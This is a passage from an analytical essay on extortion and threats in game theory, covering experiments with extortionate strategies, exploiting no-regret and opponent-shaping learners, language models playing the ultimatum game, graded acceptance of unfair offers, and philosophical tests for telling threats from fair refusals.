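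Resisting cost the students money. Those who faced the strongly extortionate program won €7.65 on average, or just under 13 cents a round, on top of €10 for turning up. If they had cooperated in every round, they would have made about 19 cents a round and the program about 37. Hilbe and colleagues estimated, by comparing the students with one another, that cooperating in 10% fewer rounds cost a student 1.1 cents a round and this program 2.9 cents. They describe this as costly punishment. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

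The students might have failed to learn in time that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, yet students learned to cooperate with them. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the students meant to punish anyone. The students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. The generous programs began by cooperating and always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, while the extortionate ones began by defecting. Someone who tended to copy the program's last move would therefore have cooperated with the generous programs and resisted the extortionate ones, so an extortioner gains little whether its targets mean to punish it or are only copying its moves.

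*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* includes a reanalysis of the same data and casts doubt on whether selfish learning can fully explain how people adapt in repeated games. Cooperating fully with a generous program was both the fairest and the most profitable choice. With an extortionate program, the most profitable choice was also the most unequal, so students had to choose between money and fairness.

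Punishment doesn't always reform an extortioner. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports an experiment in which people played both roles, and some versions offered a €10 bonus for outdoing the other player. Those who played extortionately earned less from the game itself than people in the version without a bonus, who played more generously. The extortioners came out ahead only when the bonus was included. Their partners often defected in response, reducing their own earnings too, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. If Alice gains from beating Bob as well as from her own score, losing points may not stop her from extorting him.

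Extortion can also work better when the target knows the exact terms. In the experiments in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, one player could try to get more than the mutual-cooperation payoff by cooperating only some of the time. Those who cooperated often enough got more cooperation from their partners when the partners could see the probability of cooperation than when they saw only the outcomes. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* that extortion also emerges readily when one player has more strategic power than the other. The students' resistance in the 2014 experiment is therefore weak evidence about targets who know the exact terms or have less power than the extortioner.

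### Playing against a no-regret learner

Computer scientists have studied learners that measure their performance by regret. A learner's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by repeating its best single move every round, with the other player's moves unchanged. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

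In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) worked out how much a player, whom they call the optimiser, can gain when she knows her opponent is a no-regret learner. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can get by committing to a strategy in a one-shot game. Under mild conditions, the optimiser can get as close as she likes to this value per round against any no-regret learner.

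The optimiser does this by playing the leader's strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply she wants is strictly better for the learner than any other. Every other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so the learner can avoid building up regret only if the share of rounds in which it chooses those replies shrinks towards zero. The optimiser doesn't need to announce her commitment or use a visible device, because the learner discovers the effects of that commitment from its own payoffs.

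This theorem does not cover Alice's extortion. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns at least 1 more than cooperating against the same move. A learner that judges its individual moves by regret will therefore end up defecting, so Alice can't extort it. She can extort Bob because he adjusts a whole strategy and judges it by his earnings over many rounds, which reflect how his moves affect hers. He learns that cooperating makes Alice more cooperative, but he doesn't consider why she behaves that way or whether she would change if he held out.

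Deng and colleagues proved that the optimiser cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, or if the learner has only two moves. The same is true if the learner has no "swap regret", meaning it could not have gained significantly by replacing one move with another every time it played the first.

She can sometimes get more from a "mean-based" learner, which nearly always plays whichever move would have earned most so far. Many standard learning algorithms behave like this. Deng and colleagues give an example with the payoffs below, where the optimiser chooses the row and her payoff comes first. (The 0.01 stands for any very small gain.)

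| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value of this game is 0. The optimiser profits only if she plays Bottom more than half the time and the learner plays Right, but a learner who saw her commit to playing Bottom that often would play Middle.

Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds. The optimiser plays Top for the first 500, and the learner settles on Left. By then Left has earned the learner a total of 5, while Right would have earned 0 and Middle would have lost 500. The optimiser then switches to Bottom, and after about five rounds Left's total falls below Right's. Middle is now the learner's best reply, but its total is so low that it takes the rest of the game to catch up with Right's. The learner therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the optimiser earns 2 in each. She averages 0.99 a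 round over the whole game.

The learner finishes with nothing but has no regret, because no single move would have earned more over all 1,000 rounds. It does have swap regret, because it would have earned about 495 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. The optimiser lures it with a small reward instead of threatening it, and she does better than she could against a case-by-case target that saw everything she was going to do. Deng and colleagues left open how to find her best plan in general, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies how hard such problems are to solve.

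### When both sides are learning

In machine learning, "opponent shaping" means choosing one's behaviour to steer how another agent learns. A "naive learner" is an agent that repeatedly changes its policy in the direction that would most increase its own payoff, assuming the other agent's policy stays fixed.

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an early shaping method from 2018, calculates how its own adjustment will change the opponent's next one. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), LOLA requires knowing the opponent's learning rule and accounts only for immediate effects on the opponent's learning.

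*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that looks further ahead by treating each complete match as a single move in a longer game and learning which policy to use in the next match. They tested it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each side −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. If only one side defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3.

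| Match-up | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner against naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA against naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS against naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS against LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS against M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse against M-FOS than if it had always defected, which would have guaranteed it at least −2. Press and Dyson's kind of extortion could not have done this much damage. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated enough, then alternated between defecting and a policy close to extortion. As in the example with Top and Bottom, the learner was always adjusting to something the other side had just stopped doing. Lu and colleagues also tried an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and play a best reply to it. Against this opponent, M-FOS averaged −0.71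 with a strategy close to Press and Dyson's, which nobody had programmed into it.

When both sides attempt shaping, both can lose heavily. Lu and colleagues also used the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each loses 100 if neither swerves. LOLA usually drove straight against a naive learner, which learned to swerve, and averaged 0.94. But two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each, because each treated the other as a naive learner.

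M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, mostly by playing something close to tit-for-tat. To learn this, they had to start training against naive learners and gradually face more copies of themselves. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got a similar result without separating naive learners from shapers. Their agents were sequence models, which can use the history of moves to adapt to an opponent during a game, while training changes the model more slowly.

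Weis and colleagues studied the process in three steps. They first trained an agent against many randomly chosen fixed strategies, and it learned to work out during a game which strategy it faced and how best to respond. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it, and the second agent learned to extort the first. Finally, they trained two extortionate agents against each other. Two fixed extortioners would have stayed at mutual defection, but each agent's attempts at extortion encouraged the other to cooperate, and further training strengthened this change until both were cooperating.

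Weis and colleagues found that learning agents came to cooperate with one another when half their training games were against random fixed strategies. The agents learned to defect if they trained only against another learner or were told what kind of opponent they had. This suggests that being open to extortion can help learners cooperate when both sides are open to it, although the evidence comes from small models playing one simple game.

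Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a learning rule that adjusts its policy using only the moves it observes and its own payoffs. To make it harder to exploit, they repeatedly trained new opponents to take advantage of it, then trained it further against them. They report that it came first in a tournament of shaping methods, both overall and when each method played against itself. Its result against itself is weaker evidence about selfish learners, because when two copies played each other in training, Lee and colleagues rewarded each with the average of their two payoffs, which removed any reason for one to extort the other.

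## The ultimatum game: low offers, counter-threats and graded acceptance

Bob could learn to give in to Alice's extortion, and Alice could learn to stop, because they played many rounds. The ultimatum game has only one, so a responder who refuses a bad offer gets nothing and can't earn a better offer later by refusing. If she follows CDT, she accepts $1 out of $10, because she can't change the offer once she sees it, and accepting leaves her a dollar richer than refusing. She also accepts if she follows EDT, because she already knows the offer. If offers have to be in whole dollars and the proposer knows how she reasons, he offers $1 and keeps $9.

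Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, thinks the smallest offer a rational responder should accept is more than $1. An LDT responder's policy of refusing $1 can get her a better offer if the proposer can foresee it, so she sticks to it even after receiving a bad offer.

### The doomsday device

Yudkowsky remarks in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* that anyone who offers $1 would probably give in to a doomsday device, so a responder could exploit a proposer who follows CDT's advice. Suppose the responder has set up a nuclear bomb that will go off unless the proposer offers her the whole $10. Offering $10 leaves him with nothing, but any other offer kills him, so he offers $10.

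*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* describes a game for $100 in which the responder, Becky, promises to pay a friend $10,000 if she accepts less than $99.99. Adam, the proposer, knows that she will now refuse anything lower, so he offers her $99.99 and keeps a cent, unless he made a binding commitment first. Threatening him with a bomb would get her only that last cent. Without one, the worst she can do is refuse and leave Adam with nothing, so she has to let him keep something in return for agreeing.

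The promise is also a much safer gamble. Suppose a responder in the $10 game who would otherwise get $1 uses a promise like Becky's to demand $9. She gains $8 if the proposer gives in and loses $1 if he doesn't, so by the payoff condition the demand is worth making if he is more than 11% likely to give in. With the bomb, she gains $9 if he gives in, but if he doesn't, she loses the $1 and everything the bomb destroys. Even if she values that at only $1,000, she has to be more than 99% sure he will give in, and Yudkowsky's "probably" falls short of that.

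How likely the proposer is to give in depends on why he made a low offer. If he was looking for his best reply, he will give in when that becomes his best reply. If he misjudged the responder, perhaps because he read in an economics textbook that people accept anything, he could still be very stubborn himself, since that is a belief about other people. If he is a bully who has decided to offer everyone $1 whatever happens, he won't give in and the bomb will go off.

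### What people accept

It also matters whether low offers are a good way to make money, and there is plenty of evidence about that. The acceptance rates that Yudkowsky quotes come from an experiment by Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*. They showed 306 students in California 20 offers from a pot of $10, four each of $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1. They told the students that each offer came from a different earlier participant, and said that they would pay a few students, chosen at random, according to their decisions. De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, had given 403 students in Belgium a similar task with €10, though without any offers of €4. Multiplying each acceptance rate by what the proposer would keep gives his average income:

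| Offer | Accepted in California | Proposer's average | Accepted in Belgium | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | $4.80 | 98% | €4.90 |
| 4 | 79% | $4.74 | – | – |
| 3 | 45% | $3.15 | 45% | €3.15 |
| 2 | 27% | $2.16 | 17% | €1.36 |
| 1 | 20% | $1.80 | 11% | €0.99 |

To earn the most from the Californian students, a proposer should have offered $5, or perhaps $4, since average earnings from the two offers differ by six cents, which is less than the sampling error. Offering $1 would have earned him $3 less on average.

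These rates depend a good deal on how the experimenters run the game. In an earlier study, Calvillo and Burgeno made students from the same university a single offer of $2 each, and 54% accepted. That is twice the rate in the later study and would earn a proposer $4.35 on average. People may become more demanding when they see good and bad offers side by side, so the table could exaggerate how much a proposer loses by making a low offer to somebody who sees only that one.

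Refusal rates also differ between populations. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers refused offers of 30%. The size of the sum matters too. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) summarises a study by Andersen and colleagues in which 916 people in Indian villages divided sums of between 20 and 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sums grew, proposers offered smaller shares and responders became less likely to refuse low offers. Many people who refuse low offers are therefore not refusing targets in the strict sense, because they will give up some money to turn down an insulting offer, but not months of wages.

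Alexander describes part of Yudkowsky's work as an attempt to show that the way people really play the game is more rational than the textbook answer. If people refused low offers because they had reasoned well about policies, one might expect better reasoners to refuse more often. Both sets of students also took a test of cognitive reflection, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. (If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) Students who scored higher accepted slightly more of the unfair offers in Belgium (a correlation of 0.27) and slightly more offers of all sizes in California (0.14). This suggests that refusals have more to do with anger than with careful thought, but it is weak evidence, since people who are good at puzzles are also more likely to work out the textbook answer. De Neys and colleagues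 mention that chimpanzees and very young children also tend to accept unfair splits, presumably without working out that answer.

People who refuse unfair offers don't seem to be more fair-minded in general either. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* reports experiments in which they were no more generous or cooperative than others in other games. They may just dislike being pushed around. Their motive matters little to a proposer who only wants to know whether they will refuse.

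### What a low offer reveals

A proposer who knows these acceptance rates and cares only about money will offer about $5, but he would still hand over $10 to a responder who threatened him with a bomb. Many people who would give in to a threat therefore never make a low offer, because they have worked out that it would earn them less on average.

Suppose that 60 proposers out of 100 would give in to a threat. Fifteen of them think responders will accept anything, so they offer $1. The other 45 know that responders won't, so they offer $5. Another ten proposers are bullies, who offer $1 and never give in. The last 30 offer $5 because they think it is fair, and they never give in either. Of the 25 proposers who offer $1, 15 would give in, which is 60%. Of the 75 who offer $5, 45 would give in, which is also 60%. In this population, a low offer is no evidence about whether the proposer would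 give in. If five of the bullies offered $5 instead, 75% of those who made low offers would give in, and Yudkowsky's inference would have some support.

So a low offer can be evidence, though not proof, that a proposer is exploitable. The strength of that evidence depends on how common bullies are and how well proposers know their responders. It also tends to arrive too late. In a one-shot game, by the time the responder sees the $1 offer, she has missed her chance to set up the bomb. She can use what she has learned only if she deals with the same person again.

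### Language models in both roles

Experiments with language models come closer to testing the inference, because the same model can play both roles. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models what they would offer and what was the smallest share they would accept. They used sums from $10 to $10,000, varied whether each side was a person or an AI, and repeated each prompt 50 times. On average, the models answered as follows:

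| Model | Share offered | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The models that offered less were mostly also willing to accept less, as Yudkowsky's inference requires. GPT-5 mini made the lowest offers and would have accepted almost anything. But the comparison covers only six models, five of which could run on a laptop, and nobody threatened any of them. The averages also hide large differences between prompts. Llama 3.3 70B offered over 90% when it was dividing money with another AI on its own behalf, but only about 20% when it was advising a human on what to offer an AI.

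When Mistral advised a human playing against an AI, one of its answers was to keep $1 and offer $9 so that the other side would be sure to accept. In a revised version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that such offers look altruistic but reflect the risk of refusal. A responder wouldn't need a bomb to exploit this proposer, because the possibility that she might refuse already gets her most of the money.

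This extreme generosity may be disappearing. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, and each offered 30% to 47% on average. They still earned 25% to 63% less than Gu calculates they could have.

Other models hardly seem to take the risk of refusal into account. Polachek and colleagues compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the other side has to take whatever it is given. A proposer who worries about refusal should offer more in the ultimatum game. Five of the ten models did so, but the other five, including GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game. DeepSeek-R1 behaved most like the textbook proposer. Its most common offer was one rupee, and in its written reasoning it worked out how little it could offer without being refused. A responder's reputation for refusing might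 influence a proposer like that, but probably not one that ignores the risk of refusal.

### Graded acceptance

If a responder refuses everything below $5, a proposer who knows this will offer her $5. This policy deters greedy offers, but it is wasteful when the two honestly disagree about what is fair. If he sincerely believes $4 is fair and offers it, she refuses and they both get nothing.

Graded acceptance means accepting an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that making it gains the proposer nothing over a fair one. If he offers *x*, he keeps 10 − *x* when the responder accepts. If she accepts with probability *p*, he gets *p*(10 − *x*) on average, compared with 5 from an even split. She therefore needs

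*p* < 5/(10 − *x*).

In his reply to Alexander, Yudkowsky suggests staying a little below this limit and widening the gap with each dollar, so that greedier offers always earn the proposer less. If the gap is half a percentage point for an offer of $4, one point for $3 and so on, the results are:

| Offer | Limit on *p* | Responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Californian students accepted |
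|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83.3% | 82.8% | $4.97 | $3.31 | 79% |
| $3 | 71.4% | 70.4% | $4.93 | $2.11 | 45% |
| $2 | 62.5% | 61.0% | $4.88 | $1.22 | 27% |
| $1 | 55.6% | 53.6% | $4.82 | $0.54 | 20% |

The proposer averages slightly less than $5 with any offer below $5. If he honestly thinks he deserves $6, they still make a deal more than four times out of five. Yudkowsky says the aim is to limit what both sides lose through such disagreements, not to punish greed. But when the responder's dice roll requires her to refuse $4, she gives up $4 she could have had, so a CDT responder would need a commitment device or a reputation to protect in order to refuse.

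The $5 comes from a standard measure of fair division called the Shapley value. It gives each player the average amount they add when the players join one at a time in a random order. Neither player can earn anything alone, so whoever joins second adds the whole $10. Each has an even chance of being second, so each gets $5.

Yudkowsky published an early form of the idea in a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, and credited it to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the post, two programs play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which steady cooperation would give each of them 12 points. If one program insists on other terms because its idea of fairness is different, the other can agree, but only to terms that leave the first with less than it would have got from the split the second thinks is fair.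 *Cooperative Oracles* gives a mathematical version in which each player has a "fair set" of outcomes that it doesn't regard as exploitative.

Yudkowsky later used randomising to produce the small loss for the other side, first in his 2016 account of the ultimatum game and then in *Project Lawful*, an online novel in which children learn the rule by dividing 12 sweets. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates the novel's example with $10 to divide. By 2024, supporters of the rule were applying it to threats as well as offers.

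Responders following the rule in the table would accept low offers much more often than the students did, except at $4. One possible reason for the difference is that some responders will accept anything. If 5% of responders do, and the rest follow the table, a proposer who offers everybody $1 averages $5.03, slightly more than he would get by being fair. The other responders can make $1 offers pay less than fair ones by refusing them more often. If a fifth of responders accept anything, the rest have to accept $1 offers less than 44% of the time, and if half do, less than 11%. But each of them loses the whole offer whenever she refuses, and she has little influence on what proposers expect from the whole group.

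Yudkowsky's own political example is also harsher than the table. Suppose a group's votes would raise a candidate's chance of winning by 10 points, and a fair concession to the group would cost her 5 points among other voters. She offers a smaller concession that costs her only 1. Yudkowsky suggests that the group might then vote so that she gains 2 points, twice what she gave up, for a net gain of 1. Graded acceptance would let her gain almost 6, for a net gain just under the 5 points she would have got by being fair. Yudkowsky calls his figures a rough guess, but they show that the general idea allows very different degrees of severity.

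### Giving in to most threats

A target can respond to a threat in the same way, by giving in with a probability just low enough that the threat isn't worth making. Under the payoff condition, that probability must be below (*c* + *k*)/(*g* + *c*). So Bob should pay Alice slightly less than one third of the time if pressing the button costs her $500, and slightly less than 83% of the time if it costs her $5,000.

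The limit can be very high if carrying out the threat would be disastrous for the threatener. Suppose two drivers play a game of Chicken in which a crash costs each of them 100. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other driver gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average, which is a reasonable idea of a fair result. Suppose one driver instead commits to going straight. If the other swerves with probability *p*, the committed driver gets 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average. This is less than 2 if *p* is below 102/105, so the limit is about 97.1%.

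If the other driver swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver averages 1.85 and would have done better to toss the coin. At 98% he would average 2.90 and do better than the coin toss, so a difference of one percentage point decides whether the threat is worth making. When threatened, the driver who swerves 97% of the time averages −3.97, compared with −1 if he always swerved and −100 if he never did.

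Graded acceptance is therefore much less dangerous than flat refusal when some people make threats regardless. Suppose that everybody threatens a driver who always swerves, so that he averages −1, and that other drivers get the fair payoff of 2 whenever nobody threatens them. A driver who never swerves does better than the one who always swerves only if fewer than 3% of the people he meets threaten him anyway, while a driver who swerves 97% of the time does better if fewer than about 50% do.

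Graded acceptance also weakens the objection that FDT tells people to ruin themselves over a small payment. In mechanical blackmail, where the blackmailer gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if it refuses, she loses an average of $1 by threatening a target that pays 99.9% of the time. If a letter arrives by mistake, such a target loses about $2,000 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 it would lose by always refusing. One target in a thousand is still ruined, and at that moment it would rather have paid, so Schwarz could raise the same objection to that case. If the blackmailer would lose almost nothing by publishing, the target can hardly ever pay without making blackmail profitable, and graded acceptance is then much the same as refusal.

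### Weak points of the rule

The rule assumes that a refusal ends the matter, which is rarely true of real negotiations. Suppose the responder follows the table and judges every new offer separately. The proposer can then average $7.14 by opening with $1, which she accepts 53.6% of the time, and offering $5 if she refuses. To stop this, she would have to accept the later offer of $5 less than 8% of the time. If she knew that a better offer was coming, she could refuse all the low ones, but she usually can't tell which offer is the last. A proposer may also have a good reason to come back. He might have sought a deal elsewhere, done worse than he had hoped, and become willing to pay more. Refusing him would waste a worthwhile deal, but accepting would reward anyone who pretended to be in his position.

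The responder also has to know how much the proposer stands to gain. As *Deliberately Ignoring Inequality to Avoid Rejecting Unfair Offers* points out, responders in the standard game know how much money the proposer has received. If the proposer has $20 but the responder thinks he has $10, she will accept an offer of $4 about 83% of the time. He then averages $13.25, more than the $10 he would get from a fair split, so proposers have good reason to understate the amount.

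To use graded acceptance against a threat, the target has to know how much the threatener would lose by carrying it out. If the committed driver would lose 20 in a crash instead of 100, the other driver should swerve less than 88% of the time. Swerving 97% of the time would give the committed driver an average of 4.25, more than twice his fair share. A threatener facing a case-by-case target wants to look as if punishing would hurt him little, so that the target believes he will do it. But a target that uses graded acceptance gives in more often when the threatener has more to lose, so against that target he wants the harm to look severe.

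Honest disagreements about fairness can still cost both players money. If the proposer thinks an even split is fair but the responder thinks she deserves $6, she will refuse his $5 offer slightly more than 20% of the time. If he thinks he deserves $8 and she thinks $5 each is fair, almost 40% of their deals fail. People who deal with each other repeatedly might reduce these losses by adjusting their ideas of fairness. But if someone lowers her idea of a fair share whenever a deal fails, other people have a reason to make deals fail.

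*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who told his boss how likely he was to stay after each possible result of his annual review, from 100% for the best rating down to 50% if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, for which he had promised to stay with probability 90%, so he rolled a ten-sided die, got a 6 and stayed. His boss didn't see the roll. The employee had offered to arrange a random draw that the company could check, but the company didn't think it necessary. Without a check, an employee who liked his job could hide a bad roll, and a boss who suspected this would have less reason to worry about giving a low rating. The employee ran a risk analytics team, and a reader warned that in most workplaces such a scheme would permanently damage trust in the employee.

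Another comment on the same post argues that a published list of probabilities can't get a better offer from a calculating proposer than a flat refusal to accept less than half can. This seems right. Under flat refusal, offering $4 rather than half costs him $5, but under the table above it costs him only 3 cents on average. An optimistic proposer might accept that loss for a good chance of keeping $6. The responder can increase the penalty by refusing more often, but she then loses more whenever the disagreement is honest. The rule also can't change the offer of a proposer who fixed it before hearing about the rule.

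Yudkowsky admits that nobody has derived this solution from the first principles of LDT. He replies that CDT can't derive Nash equilibrium from first principles either, because each player has a reason to settle on the equilibrium only if he assumes that the other already has. That may be a fair point against CDT, but it doesn't help a responder work out what to count as fair. The formula would work just as well for a responder who thought her fair share was $9. She would accept an even split slightly less than 20% of the time, and a proposer looking for his best reply would offer her $9.

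## Telling a threat from a fair refusal

A responder who vows to refuse anything below $9 is trying to take nearly all the money, and most people would say she is threatening the proposer. A responder who vows to refuse anything below $5 is doing something very similar. If he offers her $4 and she refuses, she gives up $4 and he gives up $6. Yudkowsky thinks a sensible agent turns down unfair offers and also ignores threats. This advice is consistent only if turning down an unfair offer is not itself a threat, because otherwise a sensible proposer would ignore it.

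### Three tests

One test is whether the speaker would do the same thing if the target could not respond. Yudkowsky relies on this when he asks how someone would treat a rock. Nozick drew a similar line in his 1969 essay "Coercion". *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, sets out his example of an employer who says he will close his business if the workers vote for a union. The employer is threatening them if he would rather stay open with a union than close, but only warning them if he would rather close than deal with a union and is just letting them know. Philosophers disagree about an employer who would close but mentions it to sway the vote. Their disagreement hardly matters to a worker deciding how to vote, because the business will close if the union wins, whatever the employer's motive for saying so.

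Another test is whether the target would rather the whole interaction had never happened. In the discussion of Alexander's essay, Yudkowsky imagined bargaining over an artwork with somebody who values his own life at $1 billion. If the trade would gain this person $1 million, a 10% chance of being refused costs him $100,000 on average. A 0.01% chance of being shot costs him the same. But he has a reason to help the trade go ahead, whereas he would much rather never have met the gunman.

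The baseline test is whether the act would leave the target below the baseline. According to *Coercion*, Maximilian Kiener's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick considered two baselines: what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning offers to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick thought one should use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes this a threat, but critics objected to letting the answer depend on somebody's preferences.

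The normal course of events can also be a poor guide. If someone will save a drowning man only on a certain condition, Nozick's test counts this as a threat where people routinely rescue one another and as an offer where they don't. According to *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a handout from the same course, Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off but is only making them a poorer offer.

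*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* observes that most philosophers since Nozick have explained coercion by how the target's situation changes. They mainly wanted to know when somebody has been coerced. A refusing target instead wants to know whether its refusal would stop people from making such demands, so it has to consider what the speaker would otherwise do.

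### A lender, a buyer and a customs officer

Suppose a borrower stops paying his mortgage and the lender says it will repossess the house. Because the lender can sell the house, it would repossess even if the borrower had vanished and could not respond. The borrower was glad to get the loan, and he agreed to its terms. By all three tests, the lender is not threatening him, and a borrower who refused to "give in" would just lose his home.

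The answer is less clear if the house is worth so little that evicting the borrower costs more than the sale brings in. The lender might still evict him to keep other borrowers paying. It would do so even if this borrower couldn't respond to the prospect of eviction, but not if no borrower could. The test has to cover all the targets together. Otherwise a gangster who hurts everyone who refuses him, in order to frighten the rest, would not be making threats. But if the test covers them all, the lender is threatening a borrower who accepted the terms and would not have got the loan without them.

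A buyer who walks away is harder to classify. Suppose a car is worth $5,000 to its seller and $8,000 to the buyer. Yudkowsky compares a buyer who stubbornly offers no more than $5,300 to a proposer who offers $1 out of $10, since the seller gets only a tenth of the gain from trading. If she asks for $8,500, the buyer does best to leave. If she asks for $7,000, he would gain $1,000 by buying, and he would pay that price to a machine that could not lower it. So if he walks away from her at $7,000 to make her accept less, the unresponsive-target test counts that as a threat. The other two tests don't, because she still has her car and was glad to have a customer.

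Suppose a customs officer says he will burn a trader's silks unless the trader gives him a share. This is a threat by all three tests, because burning the silks gains the officer nothing, the trader would rather have taken another road, and people can normally expect to keep their goods.

The reader of Alexander's essay who suggested this example pointed out that it can have the same payoffs as the ultimatum game. The trader offers the officer a share of silks worth $10, and if the officer isn't satisfied, neither gets anything. So we can't tell from the payoffs alone whether someone is making a threat. The obvious difference is that the trader already owned the silks, whereas the proposer has no money until the responder agrees. Even that can be disputed. If customs duties pay for guards who keep robbers off the road, the trader may be glad the customs post exists, and the officer could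 say he is only enforcing the law.

### Legal punishment

Philosophers have long treated law enforcement as a central case of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view from Aquinas, who thought the law had to restrain some people by "force and fear", to Kant, who defended state coercion as a way of stopping people from interfering with others' freedom. If a refusing target should ignore threats, it matters whether legal punishment counts as a threat.

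Suppose it costs $50,000 to jail a thief whose thefts each do $10,000 of harm. If he would otherwise steal six more times, jailing him is worthwhile even if it deters nobody, but if he would never steal again, it is worthwhile only because it deters other people. The state says the same thing to both kinds of thief, but by the unresponsive-target test it is warning the habitual thief and threatening the one who would steal only once.

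In another online discussion, a supporter of refusing threats accepted a conclusion much like this one. He argued that smarter people might still lock criminals up to prevent further crimes, but that punishment meant only to deter would not work on smarter people. A reader answered that if preventing crime is in everyone's interest, a smarter population should be able to make punishment work at least as well as it does now. The reader's argument seems stronger, because agents whose cleverness left them unable to deter theft would be doing worse than ordinary people.

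A thief who has just been caught would probably rather live without legal punishment, but before he knew whether he would be tempted to steal or be robbed, he might have preferred to have it. Hobbes gave one reason to want punishment. If nobody punished people for breaking contracts, whoever had to perform first could not trust the other side, and both would lose by not making the deal. An updateless agent, which judges its policy in advance, might therefore obey laws of this sort even if they exist only to deter. This argument does not support laws that benefit only the rulers.

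Some philosophers hold what Kiener calls "moralised" views, on which a just punishment is not coercive. On these views, an employer who threatens to fire a worker coerces her if he demands sex, but not if he demands that she do her job. Opponents reply that a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot is coercing him just as a robber would. The gunman can't tell from the officer's right to shoot whether the officer will shoot, or whether officers would stop making such demands if gunmen ignored them.

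In the table, each "yes" is a reason to call the act a threat:

| Act | Pointless if targets could not respond? | Would the target rather never have dealt with the speaker? | Leaves the target below the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repossessing a valuable house | No | No | No |
| Walking away from a price worth paying | Yes | No | No |
| Burning a trader's silks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jailing a one-time thief to deter others | Yes | Depends on when you ask | Not if the punishment is just |

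### Is refusing $4 a threat?

If a machine always offered $4, the responder would do best to take it. Refusing $4 makes sense only as a way to influence proposers who could offer more, so the refusal is a threat by the unresponsive-target test. People seem to consider what the proposer could have done. Yudkowsky notes that responders are far more likely to accept $2 if they know the rules kept the proposer from offering more.

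In July 2026, a LessWrong post, *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*, argued that the forum's usual advice contradicts itself. In the post's example, the proposer plans to offer $1 because he wants more money, not to hurt anyone. The responder tells him that if he offers less than $5, she will make sure they both get nothing. Her vow benefits her only if he gives in, which the post treats as the defining feature of a threat. The post compares her to someone who says he will leave his partner unless she does the dishes right now. He doesn't want to break up over the dishes, and he says it only to people he expects to give in. If his partner should refuse to give in, it is hard to see why the proposer shouldn't also refuse the responder's demand.

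Several people answered that the difference is fairness. One suggested that a threat is a consequence the wider culture considers illegitimate, so refusing an uneven split is not a threat but refusing anything under $9 is. This fits how people use the word. But the culture around Nozick's slave owner presumably accepted the beatings, and people who disagree about what is fair will also disagree about who is threatening whom.

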